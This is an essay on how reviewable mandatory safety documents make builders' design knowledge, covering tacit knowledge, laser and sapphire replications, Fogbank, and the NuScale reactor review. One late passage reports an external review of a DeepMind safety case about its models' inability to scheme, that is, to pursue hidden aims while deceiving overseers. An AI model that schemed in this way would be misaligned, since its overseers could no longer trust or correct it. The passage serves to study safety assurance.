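# How far mandatory safety documents make builders' design knowledge reviewable

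## Safety documents, design reasons and tacit knowledge

Companies that make reactors, aircraft or medicines must give a regulator a written account of what they made, how they tested it and why they think it is safe. The regulator uses this account to decide whether to allow the product's use. The companies know far more about the design than anyone else, and they also want approval. The regulator's reviewers were not present for the design work, the failed tests or the arguments over which version to drop, and they learn much of what they know about the design from documents. Developers of advanced AI models now write similar documents, some by choice and some because a law requires it.

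A design is reviewable when an outsider can check its facts, follow its reasons and find what is wrong or missing. How reviewable a document can make a design depends on the kind of document and on why some of the builders' knowledge never gets into it.

Before regulators asked for safety documents, they relied on punishments and specific rules. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) begins its history with a Babylonian code of about 1772 BC, which prescribed death for a builder whose house fell and killed its owner. Nineteenth-century legislators wrote the remedy for each known disaster into law. After 204 miners suffocated at Hartley Colliery in 1862, when a broken beam blocked the only shaft, Britain required at least two outlets for every seam. An inspector can enforce such a rule by counting shafts, but rules based on past accidents don't cover the new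 hazards of a new kind of machine. Regulators therefore gradually let builders choose their own methods and asked them to explain their choices. In 1972, a British committee under Lord Robens stated that those who create risks are responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing solutions.

### Three kinds of document

Reactor operators write safety analysis reports, which describe the plant and analyse what happens when parts of it fail. US applicants file a version called the final safety analysis report, or FSAR. It includes the plant's design bases, meaning the functions a component must perform and the values that bound its design. European nuclear regulators expect operators to keep using the safety analysis report after the plant has started up, to judge whether later changes are safe.

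Makers of aircraft software mostly file records of the process they followed. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial airplanes, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and applicants show that they met them. The guidelines do not explain why meeting these objectives should make software safe.

The third kind of document is a structured argument based on evidence. In a safety case, the argument is that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any property, such as correctness or security. British nuclear inspectors use "safety case" more loosely in their guide, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), to mean all the documents by which an operator demonstrates safety. They still look for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence.

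That trail was a late addition to safety cases. British nuclear safety cases of the 1950s and 1960s were narratives about the design. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor whose shutdown system relied on computers, and according to Rushby the engineers found that they had no good way to include computers in such a narrative. They began to require an explicit argument linking the evidence to the goals. For years people kept writing those arguments as continuous prose. In 1995 three British researchers reported that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the argument, though they often found a convincing one.

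How much design rationale a reviewer sees depends on the choice of document. Design rationale means the reasons for a design choice, including the alternatives the designers rejected. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors to expect all the options the operator considered for reducing a risk, the criteria for choosing among them, and the reasons for rejecting the rest. A process record can be complete without including any of this information.

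### An argument about a relief valve

In an invented example, a boiler's shell is safe up to 12 bar, its burner can produce at most 1.5 kilograms of steam a second, and a spring-loaded relief valve lets steam out when the pressure climbs. The maker claims that the pressure will never exceed 12 bar. The evidence is a log of 50 bench tests, in which the valve always opened between 9.8 and 10.2 bar and released 2 kilograms of steam a second. The argument linking the evidence to the claim is that the valve opens well below the limit and then releases steam faster than the burner can make it, so the pressure stops rising before it reaches 12 bar.

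All of this depends on the assumption that a valve will behave on the boiler as it does on the bench, which the maker may never have written down. That assumption is the warrant, the reason why a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1958 scheme Verheij (2009) summarises in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*. In Toulmin's own example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda generally are British subjects. A warrant may need backing (here, the nationality statutes) and is open to rebuttal (for example, if both of Harry's parents were foreigners).

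The boiler's warrant can also be rebutted. Hard water could leave scale that holds the valve shut. A fitter could have put a stop valve between the boiler and the relief valve to make repairs easier, and somebody could leave it closed. The boiler could then burst even though every number in the file was still right. A reviewer who reads the test log and compares 2 with 1.5 has checked the stated facts properly but learned nothing about the stop valve.

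Rushby calls a reason for doubting a step in such an argument a defeater, and compares it to a hazard in a machine. He recommends that reviewers propose plausible defeaters for each step and check whether the argument survives them. He prefers strictly deductive reasoning steps to Toulmin's approach, so that all the doubt is about the evidence. Under either approach, reviewers can only test the argument against problems they have thought of, such as the stop valve.

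### What builders know and do not write down

The fitter knows about the stop valve, but this knowledge is not in the file. One explanation starts from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that we know some things we cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and we recognise a face among thousands without being able to list the features we go by. Polanyi argued that we rely on many small particulars while attending to the whole they make up, and so we know the particulars only through that whole.

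Writing the particulars down does not always help. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gave the rule for staying upright on a bicycle, which is to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Nobody can ride a bicycle by following this rule. He also held that all explicit knowledge depends on tacit understanding, since somebody has to grasp what the words refer to and apply them.

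In the chapters that follow, tacit knowledge has a broad meaning: what people know and use in their work but have not written down, or cannot put fully into words. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) offers a "skeptical economist's guide" to the term, with the reasonable aim of getting economists to use it more carefully. A regulator can get some unwritten knowledge recorded by requiring people to fill in a form, but knowledge they cannot put fully into words needs a different remedy.

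A finer division comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who watched physicists in Glasgow learn a Russian measurement on sapphire. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, listed five sorts of knowledge that pass between laboratories by personal contact when papers fail to carry them. Concealed knowledge is what the first group keeps to itself, or what a journal has no room for. With mismatched salience, the two groups attend to different variables, so that one does not realise what needs saying and the other does not know what to ask. Ostensive knowledge takes pointing, showing or feeling. Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that makes the experiment work although nobody has noticed that it does. Uncognised knowledge is like the grammar of one's native language: people follow it without knowing how. (Collins later regrouped the subject into relational, somatic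 and collective kinds and, as Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, reports, complained that Polanyi had made it sound more mysterious than it is. The older list suits documents better, because it sorts knowledge by what kept it off the page.)

Four gaps follow from the list, that is, four reasons why something is absent from a safety document.

| Why it is absent | Collins's category | On the boiler | What a filing rule can do |
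|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Concealed, on purpose | The maker knows of a batch that stuck and keeps quiet | Demand it, with a penalty for omission |
| Left out as obvious or not asked for | Concealed, for lack of space; mismatched salience | Fitters lift the valve by hand every month and never thought to mention it | Ask, once someone knows the question |
| Not yet known to the builders | Unrecognised | The test crew uses softened water, and nobody has noticed that this keeps the valve clean | Require more tests and prompt reports of surprises |
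| Hard to put into words | Ostensive; uncognised | An old hand can hear from the hiss that the seat is wearing | Require a demonstration or a visit |

A filing rule is most effective against the second gap, but even there it works slowly. Whoever drafts the rule has the same mismatch as everybody else and can ask only about what has already come up. The American boiler code, first completed in 1914, now runs to more than 16,000 pages in 28 volumes, and much of that length presumably comes from questions that earlier drafters failed to ask. Between revisions, reviewers can send the applicant a formal written question, called a request for additional information in the United States and a regulatory query in Britain, but they must first suspect that there is something to ask about.

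A rule works against withholding only to the extent that someone is likely to discover the omission. The third gap is wider than Collins's category because it also includes facts that nobody knows, even tacitly, and no rule can make a company disclose those.

To address the fourth gap, Collins proposed that scientists report how hard a result was to get. His example entry lists about 165 attempts over 17 months for the first success and about seven runs for each new sample since. Readers can't learn the skill from such figures, but they can see that the work requires it. A regulator could similarly ask how many valve designs failed before one passed.

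Design rationale is harder to classify. Most of it can be written down, as the British nuclear guidance assumes, but Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, doubted that documents could ever be enough. He argued that a programmer can explain why each part of a program is the way it is, but that the explanation ultimately depends on the programmer's own judgement that a principle applies to the case, which no document contains. He described a team extending another group's compiler, the program that translates code for a machine. The team had the annotated code and long written discussions of the design, but still proposed changes that ignored facilities the documents covered in detail. The compiler's original developers saw the mistakes at once. None of the four gaps covers this case, because nothing was missing from the file.

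The computer scientist Donald Knuth, whom Miller quotes in an essay defending Naur, accepted much of this account but thought better documentation could convey everything needed to maintain and modify a program. Naur's anecdote does not settle the disagreement, because the documents may simply have been bad.

### Rebuilding, checking and finding

Much of the evidence for tacit knowledge concerns people who were trying to make something again. The physicists Collins studied wanted to build a working laser, or to make a measurement as good as the Russian one. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if weapons design stopped and no new designers learned the craft, a later programme would partly have to reinvent the bomb. Rebuilding requires more from a document than any other use, because every missing skill matters.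 A regulator needs less from it because they do not have to build the boiler.

Checking the facts stated in a safety document takes much less tacit knowledge than building the device it describes. Polanyi's rule for balancing a bicycle is useless to a learner, but someone who has never ridden could film a cyclist and use the rule to test a claim about how she took a corner. Similarly, a reviewer who could not make a relief valve can repeat its bench test. A document may therefore serve well as a list of things to verify even if no one could build from it. The reviewer still needs skill, but of a different kind from the builder's. Polanyi mentions medical students who struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in a lung X-ray, and a regulator's new recruit presumably has similar trouble reading a stress analysis.

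Finding a flaw that nobody has stated depends on knowing how such things go wrong, and people other than the builders can know that too. A reviewer who once saw a closed stop valve at another plant will ask about the valve at this plant. Familiarity with a design can even make its flaws harder to notice. Collins compares the experimenter to the native in an anthropologist's study, who cannot describe what everyone around him takes for granted until a stranger finds it odd.

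A safety document can help an outside reviewer by stating its assumptions. Rushby gives the example of an argument that part of an aircraft is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. The argument holds only if there are no other modes. A reviewer can challenge that assumption more easily if the document states it, because otherwise the reviewer must first notice it.

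People draw two rival conclusions from the fact that builders know more than they write down. One is that builders should do the safety work themselves, since only they have the knowledge and they can't pass much of it on. British practice leans somewhat toward this view. The Office for Nuclear Regulation describes the main purpose of a safety case as giving the operator what it needs to run the plant safely, which makes the regulator a secondary reader. After an explosion killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, Britain introduced safety cases offshore, and within a decade reportable accidents there had fallen by more than 75%. The fall is consistent with the idea that writing a safety case makes a company think about its own hazards, but also with other explanations, such as outside scrutiny.

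The rival conclusion is that reviewers need more than documents. They also need time on the site, talks with the engineers, their own tests and perhaps a desk inside the company. People tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and Rushby thinks the best remedy is vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view. His largest worry about safety cases is that each is a one-off that few people may read besides its authors and the regulator.

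Real failures can help to decide between giving reviewers access to the builders and adding safety staff inside the company. If the builders knew of a flaw that the file omitted, a reviewer with access to them might have caught it, while extra safety staff would have spent their time learning what their colleagues already knew. If nobody had noticed the flaw, access to the builders would have helped little, and it matters more who was looking and what they hoped to find. Sometimes the file did record the flaw, but its readers missed it.

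## Tests of what written design records convey

Kuffner and Ullman (1990) tested how much a design record conveys by recording every question that three professional mechanical engineers asked while modifying a finished design they had not worked on. Each engineer received the complete blueprints and original specifications, and an examiner who knew the designs was there to answer questions. Two of the engineers modified a machine that dips aluminium plates into a water bath to coat them, and the third modified a plastic case for three small batteries.

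The researchers counted 372 questions and conjectures (informed guesses such as "I think this is steel"). The engineers settled 40 of these from the drawings and 6 from the specifications. The examiner settled 158, and the other 168 got no immediate answer.

These figures understate how useful the documents were. More than a third of the items concerned the engineers' own changes, which no record of the old design could have covered. Asking a person is also easier than searching a drawing. The examiner had volunteered help to the second and third engineers during a warm-up, and later settled 54% and about 80% of their items, compared with 23% of the first engineer's.

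Still, the drawings did especially badly on questions about what a part was for. The examiner had to answer 78% of the 41 questions of this kind. An engineer can read a tube's width from a blueprint but has to ask someone why that width was chosen.

The engineers' guesses may matter more for safety review than the questions do. A quarter of the guesses that were checked were wrong, and many more were never checked. A reviewer who unknowingly fills a gap in a document with a plausible assumption will not send the regulator's query that would have exposed the gap.

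Karsenty (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, tested design records that do include reasons. He gave designers documents describing an earlier solution to a mechanical engineering problem and the reasons for its design decisions, and logged the questions they asked while reusing the design. According to Sutcliffe and Ryan (1997), in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, the documents contained answers to 41% of the questions, such as why the original designers had made a choice and what else they could have chosen. The unanswered 59% included questions about the properties of interfaces and how the device worked.

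The engineers with blueprints didn't have the design's purposes, and the designers had reasons for the design but no account of how it worked. A reactor's safety analysis report is supposed to contain both a design's purposes and an account of how it works, so 41% is a poor estimate of how much a nuclear reviewer could learn from one.

How much people want to know the reasons behind a design seems to depend on their job. Herbsleb and Kuwana (1993) found that designers seldom asked for rationale in meetings. Those designers were trying to get on with a design, and for that it is often enough to know what a part does. A reviewer has to decide whether a choice was acceptable, which is hard without knowing the alternatives, and the British nuclear inspectors' guide tells them to look for the rejected options. Reasons therefore probably make up a larger share of a reviewer's questions. But reviewers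 would also ask the questions Karsenty's documents left open, since nobody can judge the reason for an interlock without knowing what it does.

Designers may not write their reasons down, even when they have a notation for doing so. Sutcliffe and Ryan taught about twelve software designers at one company a simple notation for listing the questions a design raises, the options for each, and the criteria for choosing. The group then spent fifteen minutes on a safety device for a gas jet that must not cause explosions. Nearly a third of their discussion was about the notation itself. They put "robust" and "reliable" on the diagram as criteria without discussing why, and did the same with a link between software and low cost that some of them disputed. Eight months later, none of the seven designers who gave further feedback had used the notation again.

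A short seminar is weak evidence that recording reasons can't work. Management had not pushed anyone to use the method, as a regulator could. But there isn't much better evidence on either side. *Design rationale* (2008), a review of research on software rationale, found that many, perhaps most, of the field's projects had received little or no empirical evaluation.

### Copying a laser and a measurement

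In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, soon known as the TEA laser. It had been running the device in secret since 1968. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members (*The TEA Set*, 1974). The equipment for a laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

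Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one. Of the twelve transfers of knowledge he mapped, four involved somebody moving for a long period. The contact also had to be with someone who had built the laser. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

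Some scientists deliberately withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contains "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough for anyone else to do it. Scientists who received visitors were subtler. They answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, because the visitor would not know what to ask. A company can answer a regulator's questions in the same way without writing anything false.

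Other failures were unintentional. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found the machining impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of those lasers worked. The equations were correct, but readers could not tell how much they mattered. The source laboratories often couldn't tell either. One scientist had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked.

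This evidence leaves open whether documents could have been enough. Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and a British and a French group followed the Canadians by at most six months with a more advanced version. Many of the early articles were published to claim priority, so they were a poor test of how much writing can convey. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. Collins also acknowledged that he had picked a field unusually well suited to illustrating his argument.

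Reproducing the sapphire measurement took even more personal contact. Physicists at Moscow State University had reported for about 20 years that sapphire, once set vibrating, rings for an extraordinarily long time, with a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million. Until 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q much above 50 million. A Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group then tried 20 ways of suspending a Russian crystal and reached about 20 million, after which the Moscow physicists told them the crystal was not as good as they had been led to believe. The group passed 100 million in June 1999, during a second visit by the same physicist. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

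Some of what the Glasgow physicists learned from their visitor was already in print. The Russians' book included a drawing of a crystal hanging from a very short thread, which Collins thought a reader could easily take for a schematic. The Russians also mentioned that a fatty film between thread and crystal was important, and gave pork fat as an example. The Glasgow physicists used long suspensions and a commercial laboratory grease until they watched their visitor work, sometimes greasing the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose.

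An Australian group reported an independent replication in July 1999, using a tungsten wire, so the visits helped Glasgow greatly but were not the only way to get the result. Nature's editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) retold the story and called the significance of such expertise, passed from person to person, "moot".

The visits also built trust. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian results were genuine, although they had not seen a single high reading there, and they stayed convinced through months of failure. They were right and eventually succeeded. But they had been persuaded by the evident care and skill of the people they worked beside, and such people can still be wrong about their own design. A reviewer working inside a company would be exposed to the same influence, and it's not obvious how to get the knowledge without it.

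### Fogbank and the reinvention of the bomb

Fogbank is a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts that the government decided in 2000 to resume production to refurbish the W76 warhead. Most of the original staff had left by then, and engineers had to reconstruct the process from historical records. They had a tentative version by March 2007, but the material showed problems in its final tests. Finding a workable method took roughly another year and another $69 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*.

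The old process had depended on an impurity that its makers never recognised as important. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, published an account of the recovery in 2009, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* treats the impurity as the main point of that account. This is a very clear example of the third gap, knowledge that the builders did not yet have.

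The official explanations were different. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, blamed the trouble with Fogbank on sparse records from the 1980s and the departure of almost all the expert staff. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the warheads, denied having forgotten anything, as it had an obvious interest in doing. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributed the trouble to the usual difficulties of starting up a complex process, made worse by retirements.

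Fuller records would no doubt have saved time, but nobody in the 1980s would have known to describe the role of the impurity in them. A reviewer with the complete file and free access to the original staff would have missed it as well. It was testing the finished material that showed something was wrong, before anyone knew what. (The chemistry is secret, so outsiders have to take the diagnosis on trust.)

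Fogbank looks like a small example of what MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted for nuclear weapons as a whole. They based their 1995 argument on how the bomb spread and on its designers' recollections. They wrote in The Independent that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, expected producing the plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

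The most awkward evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis is the US government's Nth Country Experiment. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They produced one on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi can fairly reply that much of the unwritten skill lies in the engineering needed to turn a paper design into a bomb.

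The historical evidence has a different weakness, because a national weapons programme can be slow for many reasons. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, begins with a list of what a country needs, including fissile material, processing plants, money and institutions able to run a large construction project. A country short of any of these would be delayed even if it had all the necessary skills. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside the loss of materials and institutions. The recovery of Fogbank within a decade supports the idea that lost knowledge has to be reinvented, but suggests that reinvention isn't always very hard.

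The Livermore physicists are the more relevant comparison for safety review because reviewers also work mostly on paper. The three newcomers got far using public sources, which suggests that a capable outsider can learn to reason about an unfamiliar design without training under its builders. Unlike reviewers, however, the physicists were not looking for someone else's mistakes.

### Reviewers of safety arguments

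To test review directly, researchers could plant known flaws in a safety argument, give it to reviewers who had not seen the original, and count how many each reviewer found. They could give some reviewers only the document and let others also talk to the people who wrote it. Software researchers have long run experiments on how well inspectors detect faults. In some of them, inspectors told to look for particular kinds of fault did better than those given a general checklist. No experiment of this sort on safety arguments appears to have been published since 2020.

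There is evidence that outsiders can find bad reasoning from the text alone. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight read three industrial safety cases and found a significant number of logical fallacies, which followed common themes. However, a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. The fallacies were also not planted in advance, so the study could not measure how many the readers missed.

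*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gathered reasons for doubt from six published safety arguments and sorted them into seven broad categories. It excluded papers that mentioned no such doubts, so the collection is useful as a list of things to look for but can't show how common they are or how often reviewers notice them. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) ran an experiment on people writing arguments, rather than reviewing them, to find out whether the notation they used influenced the structure of what they wrote.

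*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners. One thought the best way to gain confidence was "a big open discussion between several reviewers and the authors", and 12 described challenging an argument by trying to defeat it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on using language models as reviewers, gives a reason why discussion might help: authors may assume that reviewers know as much about the system as its developers do. All this is plausible, but the interviews were about confidence, which people can gain before they have seen any result, as the Glasgow physicists did in Moscow.

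The closest thing to a recent trial is an actual review of a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that the company's models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while deceiving the people overseeing them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers each tested the logic of every element in one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. The review team found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms, missing warrants and unresolved doubts.

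A careful reader can find all of those faults because they are in what the developer wrote. But the text might show no sign of a test result that the developer left out, or of a weakness that its engineers had not noticed. Researchers could remove information from a document on purpose to measure how often reviewers notice that something is missing. They can't measure this in a real review, because they can count only the omissions that somebody has already found.

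## Reactor safety reports under review: NuScale and the UK HPR1000

Nuclear regulators publish a good deal about what they asked a reactor's designers and what the designers changed as a result. Two recent reviews have especially full records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed a small reactor from the American company NuScale between 2017 and 2020, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reviewed the UK HPR1000, a large reactor of Chinese design, between 2017 and 2022. Both regulators approved the designs after many changes. Nobody has built either plant as approved, so operating experience can't yet show what the reviewers missed.

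### What US law requires in an FSAR

US regulations require an FSAR to describe the plant, present its design bases and the limits on its operation, and analyse the safety of its parts and of the plant as a whole. NuScale wanted a design certification, which lets later customers build an approved design without reopening the questions that the NRC has settled. For that, the FSAR must contain enough detail for the NRC to reach a final conclusion on every safety question about the design. Some documents, such as purchasing specifications, can stay outside the FSAR, but if the NRC needs them to judge safety, the applicant must finish them and make them available for inspection.

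Applicants must show more when a design uses new kinds of safety features. In the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), the staff reminded future applicants that they must demonstrate the performance of each safety feature and show that the features' effects on one another are acceptable. The NRC must then find reasonable assurance that the plant will comply with the regulations and won't endanger the public. Reasonable assurance is a lower standard than certainty, as the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, stressed in *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018).

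The FSAR rules require much less design rationale than British inspectors expect. Applicants must explain in a separate environmental report why the designers left out features that could have made a severe accident less harmful, but they have no general duty to record why they chose one valve over another.

Applicants usually model an FSAR on others that the NRC has recently approved, so its form reflects what earlier reviewers wanted to know. This works well for a reactor that resembles its predecessors, but NuScale's reactor did not.

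### NuScale's application, step by step

A NuScale module is a single steel vessel containing the reactor core, the steam generators and the pressuriser. It sits inside a second steel vessel, the containment, which stands partly under water in a pool. The module has no reactor coolant pumps, because hot water rises from the core and cooler water sinks back to it. The NuScale design was the first submitted to the NRC that needed no safety-grade electrical supply. This disrupted the usual review process, in which each specialist reviews a chapter. The electrical reviewers could not tell how much their chapter mattered until colleagues had finished reviewing the safety systems, the controls and the accident analysis.

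NuScale and the NRC began talking in 2008, eight years before NuScale filed its application on 31 December 2016. The NRC's staff checked whether the application was complete enough to review and accepted it in March 2017, which started a 42-month review schedule.

The NRC staff accepted NuScale's application with important work unfinished. NuScale had not completed the required piping design or begun some of the related analyses, and it did those calculations while the staff reviewed the rest. Work on the emergency cooling valves was also unfinished. They included a new part, the inadvertent actuation block valve, which stops the emergency valves from opening by mistake while the reactor is at high pressure. NuScale had not described this part in the early talks, and its test results weren't available at filing. When the company ran the tests, the results led to numerous changes in the valve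 system during the review.

The staff's main written tool was the request for additional information. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which criticised many of these requests, reprinted one as a model. It concerned graphs in the FSAR showing how the reactor would cool after a shutdown. The staff could not verify the graphs because the report lacked the data needed to work out how much heat the heat exchanger could remove, so they asked for the number and area of the tubes, the maximum flow rate, and the inlet and outlet temperatures. NuScale's engineers obviously had these figures, and the staff could identify what was missing from the report and request it without visiting them.

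The NRC proposed that NuScale answer each query within 30 days. NuScale asked for 60 days, and met that limit about 70% of the time for the main application. Late answers often concerned the hardest problems.

Audits gave NRC staff access to records that NuScale had not filed. Reviewers read engineering documents, often in an electronic reading room, discussed them with the company, and then asked it to file whatever the NRC would base its decision on. Audits used to be spot checks lasting a few days, but some of NuScale's lasted many months. *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review* (Bergman, 2021), a letter from NuScale's vice president for regulatory affairs, reports that about two million pages and 100 gigabytes of test data were available for review or audit. The NRC spent over 250,000 hours on the review, including meetings, calculations and writing. That is about eight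 pages per hour, so the staff can't have studied most of the material closely.

The staff also ran their own calculations to confirm NuScale's results. Such calculations can expose a mistake that is not apparent from the applicant's description, although the reviewers still depend on the applicant for much of the input. Each time NuScale changed the design, the staff had more to recalculate.

The NRC and NuScale drew up a list to track 29 "highly challenging issues". Some concerned an incomplete design or missing supporting information. The NRC names several that led to design changes, including the emergency valves, a possible leak from the system that monitors combustible gas in the containment, and possibly unstable flow in the steam generators.

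The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, then advised the NRC's commissioners independently of the staff. It held some 40 meetings on NuScale, totalling about 440 hours, and agreed to hear about the riskier topics instead of every chapter. Bergman found the committee's review too broad but conceded it had produced useful insights.

The staff issued their final safety evaluation in August 2020. They left a few matters out of the proposed certification, among them the gas-monitoring leak and the radiation shielding where pipes pass through a wall of the reactor building. NuScale had wanted to settle the shielding details at the final design stage, as earlier applicants had done, because those details depend on where the pipes go.

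### Boron after emergency cooling

One design change on the NRC's list came from the possibility that emergency cooling could restart the chain reaction in a reactor that had already shut down. The movement of boron could cause such a restart. Boron absorbs neutrons, so operators of pressurised-water reactors dissolve it in the cooling water, as boric acid, to help control the reaction.

When NuScale's emergency system operates, valves at the top of the reactor vessel open and release steam into the containment. The steam condenses on the cold steel wall, and the water collects below until it is deep enough to flow back into the reactor vessel through a lower set of valves. It can then return to the core and boil again. This loop removes heat without pumps. But boric acid mostly stays behind when water boils, so the water around the core gains boron while the returning water has hardly any.

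This could be easy to overlook. Suppose ten tonnes of water contain 1,000 parts per million of boron, and half the water boils off and condenses elsewhere. The five tonnes left behind now have 2,000 parts per million and the condensate has almost none, but the average is still 1,000. Someone who treated all the water as well mixed would find plenty of boron, and a reviewer who checked the arithmetic would agree.

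At first the core is safer than before, because the boron has concentrated there. The danger comes later, if something pushes a large amount of the dilute water into the core at once. With less boron around the fuel, more neutrons survive to split uranium atoms, and the chain reaction may resume.

The warrant in such an argument would be the assumption that boron mixes evenly in the coolant, much like the assumption that a relief valve behaves on the boiler as it does on the bench. To challenge it, a reviewer has to ask where the boron goes, which takes knowledge of physics and some imagination, but not experience of designing the reactor.

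The NRC does not identify who first raised NuScale's boron problem or describe the change that followed. It attributes the design changes during the review partly to NuScale's work to complete the design and partly to the staff's questions and concerns. If an outside reviewer found the boron problem, the review exposed a flaw that nobody had stated. If NuScale's engineers found it, it was something the builders learned after filing, as with the valve tests.

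### The complaint about needless questions

The industry thought the NRC was asking for too much. The Nuclear Energy Institute collected the following counts, which run to November 2017 for the reviews still under way.

| Design | Year of application | Questions | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 80+ | 1989 | 532 | 10 |
| AP600 | 1992 | 5,005 | 15 |
| ESBWR | 2005 | 7,345 | 33 |
| US EPR (suspended 2015) | 2007 | 8,055 | 50 |
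| APR1400 (first three years) | 2014 | 2,378 | 29 |
| NuScale (first nine months) | 2016 | 1,111 | 22 |

About a year into the NuScale review, the institute counted 27 finished audits and eight in progress. These are not final totals, since the review had well over two years to run. (When somebody requested the total number of queries under freedom of information law in 2025, the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* gave a link to a web page instead of a number.)

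The institute's best example of a needless question concerns tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Neutrons produce a little of it in the reactor pool, and slight changes in the pool water over 60 years would raise production. The staff conceded that the amounts might be insignificant but still asked NuScale to account for the change. Doing so raised the figure for one minor source by 0.4%, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the pool's total tritium production.

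Too much detail can also cause trouble after approval. At the Vogtle site in Georgia, the NRC had insisted that the permit name the places from which the builder would dig soil for backfill. When those places ran short of suitable soil, the NRC stopped the work until the builder had amended the permit, although the permit already set quality criteria that any soil had to meet. The project lost six weeks, and the NRC's review of the amendment took four days. Every fact in a licensing document is something that the company must keep true or get permission to change. (At operating plants such as Millstone, keeping the FSAR accurate became a serious problem in itself.)

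Bergman also complained that NuScale often gave in to the staff to avoid delay, even when its own experts saw no safety benefit, and that some of these concessions materially changed the design or how the plant would operate. A change made after a query therefore does not prove that the query exposed a flaw.

The NRC accepted part of the criticism. It had sent NuScale most of its queries before tightening its guidance on them, and in some cases it should have done an audit before deciding whether a formal question was necessary. Reviewers had not always known how much the system they were reviewing mattered to the plant's overall risk. But the NRC refused to create a new appeals process, noting that NuScale had routinely taken disagreements to senior managers. It saw merit in NuScale's proposal to leave more details to later inspections and quality programmes, and had already relied on such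 programmes in some areas. However, it still had to reach a safety finding at certification. It also blamed much of the extra work on NuScale's unfinished design and late changes.

The tritium question does look pointless. But the institute picked its examples to support a complaint, and Bergman was one of the main contributors to its report. These examples show that reviewers asked some needless questions, but not how common such questions were. A needless question is also much easier to identify once it has been answered. For example, a reviewer who asks whether anyone might fit a stop valve below a relief valve will usually be told that nobody would.

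### The UK HPR1000

British regulators assess a new reactor design before anyone has chosen a site for it. The process is voluntary, though the government expects designers to use it. China General Nuclear designed the UK HPR1000 and wrote most of the submissions, with support from the French company EDF. The design was based on Fangchenggang Unit 3, which was already under construction in China.

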